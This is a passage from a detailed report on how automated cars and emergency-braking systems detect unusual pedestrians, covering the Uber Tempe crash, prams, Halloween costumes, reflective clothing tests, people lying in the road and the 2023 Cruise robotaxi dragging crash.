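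The board also counted Herzberg's crossing as a contributing factor, along with Arizona's weak oversight of testing. State law required her to use a crosswalk there, and the nearest was 116 metres away. Toxicology tests found a high level of methamphetamine, which may have impaired her judgement. In a separate statement, the board's vice chairman, Bruce Landsberg, acknowledged that some people would see this as victim-blaming. The central reservation had brick paving that looked like a footpath, which the city replaced with rocks after the crash. Herzberg's decision to cross there does not explain why the car failed to brake after detecting her 5.6 seconds before impact. Arizona law also requires drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians on any road.

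### What Uber changed and what its replay showed

Uber stopped road testing the day after the crash and resumed it in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 40 km/h. It changed the software in several ways:

- The prediction software kept an object's past positions when its label changed.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk could have the goal of crossing the road.
- The car no longer waited a second in an emergency, and it braked hard even if it could only reduce the impact.
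- The limit on how quickly braking could build up rose from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed.

Uber now kept Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking on. It also returned to two people per car and added a camera system that sounded a chime when the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

At the NTSB's request, Uber estimated how these changes would have affected the crash by running the recorded sensor data through software from September 2018. The new version identified Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross into the car's path. It would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, with almost 80 metres left.

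The replay shows that the sensor data were good enough to save her, but not which change mattered, because the new version included other improvements, some of which Uber had planned before the crash. The new software labelled Herzberg correctly, so the replay is a poor test of whether keeping the motion history would protect someone whose label keeps changing. A better test would force the software to switch between wrong labels and check whether it still predicted the crossing. The developers also knew which crash they were trying to prevent, so success on this recording is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different person or object.

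Uber reported that removing the one-second delay had not increased false alarms. That evidence came from cars travelling at up to 40 km/h on a single short loop. False alarms might be more common at 71 km/h, the speed of the car in the Tempe crash, when a car has to react to objects much farther away.

### Prams, shopping trolleys and handcarts

A crash in July 2026 involved a robotaxi and a person pushing a cart, but it is little evidence of how automated cars respond to such people, because the robotaxi did not hit the pedestrian. According to Waymo's account in ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026), another car hit the pedestrian, who was pushing a cart across a street in Los Angeles, then swerved into the opposite lane and struck a Waymo vehicle. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice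 Boulevard*, which summarises Waymo's report to the federal regulator, adds that the Waymo vehicle was driving itself.

Recent research explains why such people may be hard to recognise. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (2025), a review of camera systems for protecting people outside vehicles, notes that prams, luggage and boxes change the body's outline and can hide its central part. It warns that software often misclassifies people with these objects or treats them as background. Treating a woman with a suitcase as background could be fatal, whereas mistaking her for an ordinary pedestrian does little harm because the car should yield to both.

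A dataset maker also has to decide whether a person and the object they are using belong in one box. *SearchAD* puts a wheelchair and the person sitting in it in a single box, and does the same for a ball and the person carrying it. Its wheelchair class excludes shopping trolleys, prams and rollators (wheeled walking frames), which annotators could mistake for wheelchairs. *PMMA* treats walking-frame users as a type of pedestrian, so its category describes the person as well as the equipment. A detector trained on both datasets would be trained on inconsistent labels for where a person ends and an object begins.

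Whether a person and the bicycle they are pushing are labelled with one box or two can make a correct detection count as a mistake. Suppose a camera sees a man 1.7 metres tall from the side, pushing a bicycle 1.7 metres long. A single box around both is 1.7 metres wide, and the standard CityPersons box for the man alone would cover 41% of it, less than the half usually required for a match. A detector that finds the man but not the bicycle would therefore fail a test that expects one large box, even though it has found the part that matters most. If a detector switches between one box and two while a car is driving, tracking software may treat the man as a new object and lose his motion history, as happened with Herzberg.

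Giving the pushed object its own box lets researchers measure how well a detector finds it. The nuScenes dataset has classes for prams and for other objects that people push or pull. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) found that simply retraining a detector to include the rare classes gave an average precision of 0.1 out of 100 for prams. *Long-Tailed 3D Detection via Multi-Modal Fusion* (2023) combined the results of two networks, one that finds 3D boxes in lidar data and one that finds objects in camera images. This method scored 45.4 for prams and 57.2 for the other objects. Three other detectors in the comparison scored 0.9, 1.1 and 30.9 for prams, and between 29.1 and 34.1 for the other objects. A camera probably helps because a distant pram returns only a few lidar points, which could just as easily come from a bin.

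These scores do not show how often a car would miss the person pushing, and a car that detects a father may yield to him without detecting his pram. But the pram enters the road first. If its front edge is a metre ahead of him and he walks at 1.4 metres per second, it reaches the car's path 0.7 seconds before he does. A car travelling at 36 km/h covers 7 metres in that time. Even a perfect forecast of the father's movement would therefore be late for the child if it ignored the pram. The car needs to track the two as moving together and brake for whichever will enter its path first.

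## Halloween costumes and unusual clothing

A person in costume crosses the road much as other pedestrians do, but may look nothing like the people in a car's training data. This is common on Halloween, when children walk the streets after dark in masks, capes and painted boxes. Google and Waymo have described how their cars should handle costumed pedestrians. The best independent tests have used ordinary cars with automatic emergency braking, and less unusual clothing such as reflective jackets.

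### What Google and Waymo have published

In late October 2015, Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, invited employees to bring their children in costume to its headquarters in Mountain View, California. The children walked around parked test cars while the cars' sensors recorded them. IndustryWeek's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Learn to Behave Around Children* (2015) lists costumes of an Angry Bird, a papier-mâché planet Jupiter with legs, and a Minecraft character made of spray-painted cardboard boxes.

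A Google spokesman told IndustryWeek that the car classified every object as a pedestrian, a cycle, a vehicle or an "other object". The car combined this label with the object's speed, direction and any erratic movement to predict what the object would do. It was supposed to use movement and basic shape to recognise a child in a tall pointed hat as a child, not a go-cart with a cone-shaped antenna. Uber's software, which had almost the same categories, treated anything labelled "other" as stationary. The spokesman did not say what Google's software predicted for a child labelled an "other object".

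The party was a sensible way to collect examples. *Google's Self-Driving Cars Are Learning How to Act Around Kids* (Korosec, 2015) reports that Google's 48 cars drove 10,000 to 15,000 miles a week on public streets. That averages at most about 2,000 miles a day, so the fleet would have met few costumed children on Halloween itself. But children are easier to detect when they surround a parked car, because they are close, they fill much of the image, and anything that moves stands out against a still background. A car travelling at 40 km/h has to recognise the same child from 30 metres away.

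In a post published on Halloween, Waymo (2019) wrote that its cars needed to recognise even pedestrians dressed as witches or eight-armed spiders. The post included Waymo camera footage from Arizona of people in inflatable dinosaur costumes. Waymo explained that when a car comes across a group like this dancing on a corner, the system "recognizes there is something strange going on" and drives more cautiously.

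This approach has the advantage that the car does not need to know what the dinosaurs are. It does need to detect that they are unfamiliar, and a network's confidence may not indicate this, as Hein and colleagues showed. If the software confidently labelled a costumed child a litter bin, it would not treat the child as unfamiliar. Waymo did not explain how its system measures unfamiliarity or how much the car slows down.

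The two accounts show that the developers had thought about costumes, had recorded some, and wanted their cars to be careful around them. Neither account gives error rates. The most useful figure would be the share of people in costume that the detector misses, compared with the share it misses among people in ordinary clothes at the same distance and in the same light. By the 3/n rule, a detector that missed none of 100 costumed children at a party could still have a true miss rate of 3%, and that figure would apply only to children standing near a parked car.

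### Generated dinosaurs and real incidents

Waymo (2026) introduced its World Model, a simulator based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind system that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. The published examples include a pedestrian in a T-rex costume, an elephant, a lion and a car-sized tumbleweed. Engineers can alter a scene with a written prompt, so they could presumably repeat one crossing with many different costumes, at dusk and in the rain. Waymo did not report how its driving software responded to the T-rex.

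The simulator produces both camera images and lidar readings, but its original training was mainly on ordinary video. Waymo then trained it further to convert what it had learned from video into lidar output. The lidar points on the T-rex are therefore an estimate of what a real sensor would record. If real inflated nylon reflects laser light differently, a car could pass the simulated test and fail on the street, or the reverse. Waymo could check this by recording a few real costumes and comparing the readings. Simulation alone gave poor results in *X World*, which is a reason to make this check, although the images in that paper came from a much older kind of simulator.

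Nobody seems to have reported a robotaxi hitting a person in costume, at Halloween 2026 or earlier. This is almost no evidence that robotaxis are safe around costumed people, because they have driven so little. Waymo's cars had covered nearly 200 million driverless miles in total by February 2026, while Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year. Even if Waymo's cars had driven all those miles in one year, they would account for less than 0.01% of that year's driving. About four children die as pedestrians on a typical US Halloween, so at that share of miles, robotaxis exactly as dangerous as the average car would kill one child in roughly 4,000 Halloweens. The rate would be higher in practice because robotaxis drive in cities, where more children are on foot, but they could be ten times as dangerous as human drivers and still have a clean record.

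### What a costume changes

A child 1.3 metres tall dressed as the planet Jupiter, in a ball 1.1 metres across, is far too wide for a standard CityPersons box. A 40-centimetre pointed hat makes a child of 1.2 metres as tall as a short adult. A floor-length robe hides the legs, which could confuse a detector that relies on posture. Hidden legs matter less to a forecasting model that receives only a moving box.

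Colour matters most at night, when a black cape has little contrast with the road behind it. A mask hides the face, so software cannot use it to estimate which way the wearer is looking. Masks can also restrict the wearer's peripheral vision and hearing, according to *Childhood Pedestrian Deaths During Halloween*, a report from the CDC, the US public health agency. A car might detect a masked child but wrongly predict that she will wait for it to pass, when in fact she has not seen it.

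Lidar and radar can still detect a person in a costume. Lidar measures the costume's surface, so a person dressed as Jupiter still appears as a cluster of points moving at walking pace. If the costume is inflated, the cluster will be larger than the person, which errs on the side of safety. Radar waves mostly pass through cloth and thin plastic and reflect off the body underneath, as in some airport body scanners, though a robot costume covered in foil would itself reflect them strongly. A car with only cameras has to work out from the images that something solid is there. With any of these sensors, the car is safe only if its software will brake for an object it has not labelled a person.

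### Missing a person and missing a child

Google wrote that its cars drove more cautiously when they detected children, "costumed or not", because children may dart across the road and are easily hidden by parked cars. In the wording that 9to5Google (2015) reproduced, the caution begins once the car "identifies a child". "Child" was not one of the four categories that Google's spokesman listed, so the software must have further classified some of the people it detected as children.

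A costume can cause a car to mistake a child for an adult even when it correctly detects a pedestrian. If the car labels a child in a pointed hat a pedestrian but takes her for an adult, it will yield when she steps into the road but will not slow down in advance. The car would still pass a test that scores only the label "pedestrian". Li and colleagues found that detectors miss children more often than adults even without costumes, so a costumed child may be at risk of being missed as well as being mistaken for an adult.

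A crash in January 2026 shows how much a little advance caution can matter, although it didn't involve a costume. A Waymo robotaxi hit a child outside a school in Santa Monica. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* reported on the resulting inquiry. According to The Drive's *A Waymo Self-Driving Robotaxi Hit a Child During School Drop-Off*, the child came out from behind an SUV when the car was going 17 mph. The car detected the child immediately and braked to under 6 mph before impact. The child reportedly stood up straight away and walked to the pavement.

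Under constant braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance. Here it fell by about

17² − 6² = 253

and the square root of 253 is 15.9. A car that began the same braking at the same spot from just under 16 mph would have stopped before reaching the child. This is a rough estimate, but it suggests that driving a little over 1 mph slower could have prevented the collision. Faster detection could hardly have helped, because the child had been hidden.

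If a car mistakes an adult in a dinosaur suit for a child, its passengers lose only a few seconds. A company could therefore have its cars slow down for everybody on residential streets on Halloween evening, so that the software would not have to guess anyone's age through a costume. In its 2019 post, Waymo promised that the trained drivers then in its cars would be extra vigilant that week, but it did not mention such a rule for the software.

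### Reflective clothing and emergency braking

The closest thing to a controlled costume test comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded US research body. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 SUVs: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. All three had automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function that brakes when it predicts an imminent collision.

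Each car approached a crosswalk at 40 km/h in the dark while an adult mannequin crossed from either side. The mannequin wore black clothes, white clothes, or black clothes with either a reflective running jacket or reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The strips help human drivers, who readily recognise a walking person from the movement of a few bright points. The researchers lit the crosswalk at 0, 10 or 20 lux; 20 lux is the federally recommended level. The cars used low beams, except in two extra conditions with high beams and black clothes.

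That made 26 conditions per car. Kidd and Spivey ran up to three trials of each and stopped early when a car had clearly succeeded or failed, for a total of 167 trials. The cars hit the mannequin in 59% of them. The Honda hit it in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%, which was a single run. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed. These are the low-beam results for the two cars that struggled:

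| Car | Crosswalk lighting | Black | Reflective jacket | Reflective strips | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 53% | 0% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 58% | 0% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 62% | 0% | 32% |

The clearest evidence that strips can do harm is in the Mazda's last row, where adding them to black clothes reduced braking from 84% to zero. The Honda's first row shows no such effect, because the car did not slow for anyone in the dark with low beams. Smaller differences deserve little weight, because the trials average just over two per condition and a figure in the table may rest on only four or five runs. The Honda's drop from 95% to 62% under brighter light could be chance.

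Kidd and Spivey do not know the cause, but they suggest that the software may have interpreted the strips as separate pieces instead of one human form. A skeleton costume, with pale bones on black cloth, has a similar pattern, but they did not test one. The two cars that kept hitting the mannequin had radar as well as cameras, while the Subaru had only a pair of cameras. Sensing a solid moving body was evidently not enough to make the cars with radar brake.

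Road workers usually wear reflective strips on bright fluorescent cloth rather than black. The motoring organisation AAA tested that combination on four cars in *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025), with five runs per condition at the same speed. By day, the clothing did not worsen any car's performance. At night, a Honda Accord avoided the mannequin twice in ordinary clothes and never in high-visibility clothes. A Chevrolet Malibu improved from one run to three and a Tesla Model 3 from four to five, while a Toyota Camry avoided it every time. Together, the cars avoided the mannequin in 12 of 20 night runs with ordinary clothes and 13 of 20 with high-visibility clothes, so the totals do not show that the Accord did worse.

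The Accord reacted in some way in three of the five ordinary runs and in none of the others. If clothing made no difference, there would be about a one-in-twelve chance of all three reactions falling in the ordinary runs. That is weak evidence by itself, but another Honda had already failed to react to a reflective jacket in the IIHS test.

These results may not hold for robotaxis. Emergency braking is a last-moment backup for a driver who should be watching the road. In AAA's night tests with ordinary clothing, the Camry braked an average of 1.2 seconds before the predicted impact and the Tesla 0.4 seconds. Engineers have reason to make such a system require strong evidence before it brakes, to avoid needless hard braking. A robotaxi can slow gently on weaker evidence several seconds earlier. Waymo's cars also have lidar, which supplies its own light and so depends less on street lamps.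 But reflective material can return enough laser light to distort lidar readings, so reflective clothing could cause different problems for these cars. No comparable test of a robotaxi seems to be public.

Reflective tape is still worth keeping on costumes despite these tests, because humans still do most of the driving and the tape helps them see pedestrians. IIHS also reports that pedestrian emergency braking has a negligible effect on crash risk on dark roads, so a child would gain little at night from removing the tape to suit these systems.

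### Deaths at Halloween

Researchers agree that more pedestrians die on Halloween than on other evenings, but their figures depend on which ages they include and which dates they compare. The CDC counted 89 deaths among children aged 5 to 14 on Halloween evenings from 1975 to 1996. A Washington Post analysis, summarised by Planetizen (2019), compared Halloween with a typical day. Healio's *Halloween traffic fatalities a reminder to make residential areas safer for kids* (2018) describes the most careful study, in which the physician John Staples and colleagues compared Halloween deaths with those during the same hours one week earlier and one week later.

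| Source | Years | Ages | Comparison | Halloween deaths, relative to comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDC | 1975–1996 | 5–14 | All other evenings | 3.7 times |
| Planetizen | 2004–2018 | Under 18 | Typical day | 3.4 times |
| Healio | 1975–2016 | All | 24 October and 7 November | 1.4 times |
| Healio | 1975–2016 | 4–8 | 24 October and 7 November | 10 times |

The tenfold figure is based on small numbers. The Las Vegas Review-Journal reports 55 deaths on 42 Halloweens and 11 on the 84 comparison evenings. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 5 to 19. Children of this age account for only about 27% of the extra deaths at Halloween. Most of the others who died were older, so trick-or-treating by young children cannot fully explain the increase.

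About 74% of US pedestrian deaths from 2010 to 2020 happened in the dark, according to the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025). Comparing evenings a week apart removes most, but not all, of the effect of darkness. Until 2006, US clocks went back on the last Sunday in October, so dusk came about an hour earlier on Halloween than on 24 October. That made one of the two comparison evenings lighter in 32 of the 42 years. But even if all 11 comparison deaths had happened on 7 November, when it was at least as dark as on Halloween, the Halloween rate would still be five times as high.

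Exposure is harder to rule out, because nobody counted how many children were outside. The relationship is simple:

ratio of deaths = ratio of time spent near traffic × ratio of risk per hour

If children aged 4 to 8 spend five times as long near traffic on Halloween evening as on a normal one, a tenfold rise in deaths means each hour is twice as dangerous, but if they spend twenty times as long, each hour is half as dangerous. Staples also told Healio that some trick-or-treaters cross the street dozens of times in an evening, so even hours outside would be an imperfect measure of exposure to traffic.

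The evidence about costumes is weaker still. Staples said in a UBC Faculty of Medicine release that the findings suggested a combination of "dark costumes, excitement and alcohol" made the streets more dangerous, but the study could not separate the effects of the three. Police-reported alcohol involvement was similar on Halloween and the comparison evenings, which suggests that drinking did not play a larger role on Halloween.

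*Pediatric Traffic Injuries on Halloween in the United Kingdom* (Hsu, Wiratama and colleagues, 2021) found more child casualties between 5 and 7 p.m. on Halloween than at those hours on other days. Between 5 and 6 p.m., 29% of the Halloween casualties died or suffered serious injuries, compared with 23.5% on weekdays. This was the only one of eight hours with a clear difference in severity, so the difference may be due to chance. Hsu and colleagues write that wearing a costume at night increases the risk, but these British data also lack information on costumes and traffic volume.

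Researchers could use crash records to isolate the effect of costumes only if police noted what each child was wearing and someone counted the costumed and uncostumed children on the same streets. For automated cars, it would be easier to repeat Kidd and Spivey's crossing with a child-sized mannequin and change only the costume.

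## People lying in the road and under the car

Unlike a person in costume, someone lying in the road because of illness, drink or being hit by a car does not stand or walk like other pedestrians. A detector trained on upright people may therefore have little to recognise. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi's software lost track of her as she was thrown. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

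### How lying down affects detection

A man who is 1.7 metres tall when standing and 0.4 metres high when lying across the road fills less than a quarter as many rows of pixels in a camera image when he lies down. If a lidar's beams are 0.2 degrees apart vertically, they are 17 centimetres apart at a distance of 50 metres, so about ten hit him when he stands and about two when he lies down. Two rows of points just above the road could also come from a bag or a kerb. If he lies with his feet towards the car, he is also only about half a metre wide.

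A person lying in the road keeps still, so tracking gives the software no walking speed or heading to distinguish him from rubbish. His motion is easy to predict, because he will probably stay where he is. The difficulty is in detecting him and determining that the car should brake for him.

Detectors seem to rely heavily on legs. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) compares how often detectors trained on CityPersons miss people when different body parts are hidden. A hidden hip, knee or ankle raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 percentage points, compared with 12.2 for a shoulder, elbow or wrist and 4.7 for a part of the head. The detectors were also more likely to miss people whose legs were in line with each other. These results only hint at how detectors handle people on the ground, whose legs may be fully visible but horizontal. But detectors trained on CityPersons have little opportunity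 to learn what such people look like, since the dataset's developers left people in unusual postures out of the training examples.

*Auditing Quality Filters for Long-Tail Human Data Curation* (2026) tested whether people lying down might be hard to detect simply because they look smaller. It used 200 simulated construction scenes, each rendered with its original human figures, then with four new figures standing upright, and then with the same four in unusual poses. For a detector trained without simulated images, the share of people found was about 17 percentage points lower in the unusual poses than upright. The detector still did worse on unusual poses when the comparison was limited to people whose bounding boxes were equally tall, so height in the image cannot be the whole explanation. Replacing the original figures with the new upright ones had raised the share found by 14 to 21 points.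 The way a simulator draws people can therefore matter as much as their posture, which is a reason for caution about any simulated test of people on the ground.

### Deaths of people lying in the road

The most detailed statistics come from Japan. *For preventing fatal motor vehicle collisions with pedestrians lying on the road* (Hitosugi, 2022) reports that people lying in the road made up 0.6% of pedestrian casualties but 8.3% of pedestrian deaths, so they were about 14 times as likely to die as the average pedestrian casualty. *A Multi-Modal AI System for Detecting Pedestrians Lying on the Road* (Barua and Hitosugi, 2026) puts their death rate at 33.0% and calls this "more than double" the rate for upright pedestrians, which considerably understates the difference if the earlier shares are right.

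Drivers' eyesight doesn't explain all of the difference. A car can knock a standing person aside and cause only bruises, but it runs over a person on the ground. Someone who collapsed from a heart attack may also have been close to death before the car hit them.

These figures do not measure how often drivers fail to see the person. Barua and Hitosugi note that such collisions are associated with hit-and-runs and conclude that the driver did not see anyone. That may often be true, particularly at night, but some drivers flee because they know they have hit someone.

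US statistics make it harder to separate these deaths. *Pedestrians* (2026), a fact sheet from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, reports 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024. That total combines people who were lying down with those who were walking, running or sitting, and it excludes wheelchair users. If the Japanese share applied, nearly 600 of the dead would have been lying in the road, but this is at best a rough guide because drinking habits, street lighting and police records differ so much between the two countries.

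### A system for detecting fallen people

Barua and Hitosugi have designed a system that uses a thermal camera to detect the body heat of a person on the ground, along with near-infrared cameras, which supply their own invisible light and measure distance. Ultrasonic sensors cover the last four metres, and a microphone picks up a thud or a cry. The system uses one neural network to detect human shapes and another to detect staggering and other signs that someone is about to fall.

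In the 2026 paper, the system detected 98.2% of people by day, 95.6% on a dry night and 89.4% on a rainy night. A single colour camera, used for comparison, detected 21.4% at night. There are several reasons to doubt the system's high scores.

Barua and Hitosugi's two papers give conflicting accounts of their test. *Advanced Multi-Modal Sensor Fusion System for Detecting Falling Humans* (2025) describes 320 trials on a test track, in which a pneumatic rig dropped a dummy 20 metres in front of a car. The trials covered every combination of two speeds, two dummy sizes and four conditions of light and weather, with 20 repeats of each. It gives 98.2% as the night-time score. The 2026 paper describes the 320 trials as simulations, gives 98.2% as the daytime score, and states that no physical prototype has been evaluated.

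The results are also more precise than 320 trials allow. The 95% confidence interval for the daytime score runs from 97.4% to 98.8%, or about 0.7 points either side. For a success rate p in n independent trials, the margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.982 and n = 320, the margin of error is 1.5 points, twice the stated margin. Only some of the trials were in daylight. The paper's headline improvement of 76.8 points compares the new system by day with the colour camera by night. With both systems at night, the difference is 74.2 points.

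The colour camera was also a weak baseline. Its detector was trained mainly on upright pedestrians, and the night condition in the 2025 paper was 0 lux, or complete darkness, whereas a real car has headlights. The score of 21.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how well cars on sale detect people on the ground.

Barua and Hitosugi then estimate how detection delays affect injuries. In their example, a car travelling at 50 km/h could first detect a person 27.8 metres away, which is two seconds ahead at that speed. They calculate the speed at impact as

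initial speed − deceleration × (2.0 seconds − detection delay)

With a deceleration of 8 metres per second squared and a delay of 0.8 seconds, this calculation gives an impact speed of 15 km/h. But it assumes that the car reaches the person in two seconds, which is true only if the car doesn't brake. At 50 km/h, the car travels 11.1 metres during the delay and needs another 12.1 metres to stop, so it would stop 4.6 metres short of the person. A system that could reliably detect someone on the ground within 0.8 seconds would therefore be even more useful than Barua and Hitosugi estimate.

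A realistic trial would need to include people who have been on the ground for some time. A dummy that drops into view is easier to notice than a man who has been asleep on the road for ten minutes, because the dummy is moving. Thermal cameras may also miss him on a summer evening, when the asphalt may be nearly as warm as his skin.

### The San Francisco crash of 2 October 2023

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to investigate the technical causes of the San Francisco crash. Cruise (2024) filed Exponent's report with a California regulator after blacking out many details of the software. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, assembled a single timeline from Exponent's report and a law firm's report on Cruise's conduct.

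At about 9:29 p.m., the robotaxi, which had no passengers, was waiting at a red light beside a Nissan with a human driver. The light turned green and both cars accelerated across the junction towards a crosswalk on the far side. A woman entered the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 35 km/h without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. The Nissan's driver fled.

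The times below count from the moment the robotaxi touched her.

| Seconds | Event | How the software registered her | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −38.3 | She approaches the junction | Pedestrian, tracked | Slowing for the light |
| −7.9 | She enters the crosswalk | Pedestrian, tracked | 9 km/h |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane | Pedestrian, tracked | 22 km/h |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | Pedestrian, tracked | 28 km/h |
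| −2.0 | The Nissan is carrying her | Track dropped, then intermittent | 28 km/h |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane | Intermittent | 30 km/h |
| −0.3 | She is just ahead of the robotaxi | Last correct "pedestrian" label | 31 km/h |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer | Occupied space | 31 km/h |
| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | Object at the side of the car | 30 km/h |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi stops | Not tracked | 0 |
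| 1.83 | It moves off again | Not tracked | Up to 12 km/h |
| 8.8 | It stops for good | Not tracked | 0 |

Until the Nissan hit her, the software had correctly detected, labelled and tracked her, and had correctly predicted that she would be out of the robotaxi's lane before it arrived. But the robotaxi more than doubled its speed while she was still in that lane. Koopman considers this inconsistent with California law, which requires drivers approaching a pedestrian in a crosswalk to slow down or take other action as necessary for the person's safety. Cruise could reply that no further action was necessary, since she cleared the lane.

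A more serious gap was in how the software used its predictions. By 4.8 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman, the software's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The software checked each path against the robotaxi's own route, but Exponent found that it did not consider whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other.

Tracking of the woman broke down within a second of the first impact, probably in part because her shape and movement changed together as she went from standing almost still to tumbling over a car's roof. The software still detected an unknown object from time to time, and the robotaxi eventually braked because it detected something in the space ahead, although it had not identified it as a person.

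### Whether the robotaxi could have stopped in time

When Cruise announced the findings, it wrote that its car "unavoidably struck her". But Exponent calculated that the car would have avoided her if it had begun braking 0.78 seconds before contact, just as she landed 6.55 metres ahead. From that speed, a car braking hard at 8 metres per second squared stops in 4.2 metres, which would have left 2.3 metres, or 0.28 seconds, for the brakes to take effect. The software would have had no time to work out what had landed. It actually sent the braking command about half a second after she landed, and the car had slowed by less than 1 km/h when it hit her.

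The car had a much better opportunity to stop when the Nissan struck her, a collision the car's cameras recorded. Going by the recorded speeds, the car was then about 23 metres from the point where it later hit her. Moderate braking, at 4 metres per second squared, would have stopped it in 7.7 metres. Even after taking a full second to respond, it would have stopped almost 8 metres short of that point.

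Exponent nevertheless concluded that the robotaxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, since the robotaxi could have reacted to that impact two seconds before its last chance to brake.

Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her. It assumed that a driver takes 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake to a stop, a total of at least 3.1 seconds. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did. But a car takes longer to cover the same distance when it brakes, as in Barua and Hitosugi's example. A driver who reacted in 2.0 seconds would have travelled about 16 metres before braking and 5 metres while braking, stopping a little short of her. One who took 3.0 seconds would have hit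 her before braking. The outcome therefore depends on the driver's reaction time, and Exponent accepted that some drivers would not react to the Nissan's collision at all.

Cruise staff told the law firm's investigators that it was "unrealistic" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an impact. They may be right, but the car could have slowed down simply because a car in the next lane had just hit someone, without predicting where she would land. If she had fallen the other way, slowing down would have delayed the car by a few seconds.

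### Why the car dragged her

A Cruise car's response to a collision depended on its estimates of what it had hit, which side of the car had been touched and how severe the impact was. In this crash, the software misjudged where the woman was. Its failure to keep labelling her a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, as Exponent pointed out, because it treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a person.

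The robotaxi's software used the pedestrian's tracked position just before the impact to work out which side of the car had hit her. By then, the car's body hid most of her from its lidar sensors, which could detect only one raised leg, bent outwards towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact.

The accounts differ on her position. Exponent describes her landing face down in the lane, but a remote operator who watched the video told investigators that she was "flung onto" the robotaxi's bonnet. Koopman concludes that she was at least partly on the bonnet before the car ran over her. In either position, she was too close to the front of the car for its lidar to locate her body reliably.

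After a frontal collision with a person, the car should have made an emergency stop and stayed there. The software mistook the collision for a side impact and chose a less drastic response, pulling over to the outermost lane. This is often sensible, because a car that stops in traffic may cause another crash. The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software did not treat the spot as a suitable place to stop. With a correct map, the car would apparently have stayed still even though the software had misjudged the impact.

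The car paused for only about 0.05 seconds before moving off. Its left wide-angle camera showed her feet and lower legs the whole time, but the software detected the legs only briefly and never labelled or tracked them. The car's traction control reacted to a slipping wheel 3.8 seconds after contact, as her body resisted the movement. Two seconds later, the software registered a growing mismatch between the wheels as a fault and stopped the car. It might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet (30 metres), according to the law firm's report.

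Remote operators in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have needed their permission to move at all. That rule would have protected her even though the software had mistaken her position and the map was wrong. It would sometimes leave a car blocking a lane after a harmless bump, but an operator could usually check the video and let the car move within seconds. Exponent similarly concluded that an alert human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without checking.

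### What the recall changed

Cruise told NHTSA in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) that the fault could recur after a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path. The recall covered all 950 copies of its driverless software. To fix the fault, Cruise updated the part that detects collisions and chooses the car's response, and it stated that the updated car would have stayed still on 2 October. It did not describe any change to how the car tracked a falling person or how early it braked.

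Cruise estimated that the old software would cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If every car in the US had the same fault, the country's 3 trillion miles of driving a year would result in between 30,000 and 300,000 such collisions.

NHTSA had also opened a broader investigation into whether Cruise's cars were careful enough around pedestrians. By the time it closed, Cruise had identified 1,113 reports involving a conflict with a pedestrian, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025). Five of these were collisions, and three of the five caused injuries. The car had tried to avoid the person in all five. NHTSA closed the investigation because the recall addressed the cars' behaviour after a collision and Cruise no longer had any cars on public roads. It did not decide whether the robotaxi should have slowed down when the Nissan hit the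 woman.

Cruise also failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. More than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed officials on 3 October, but Cruise relied on a video to show it, and connection problems may have kept some officials from seeing the video properly. Cruise's first two written crash reports also omitted the dragging, and the company agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty for the omission under NHTSA's *Consent Order*. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

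### The Los Angeles police stop

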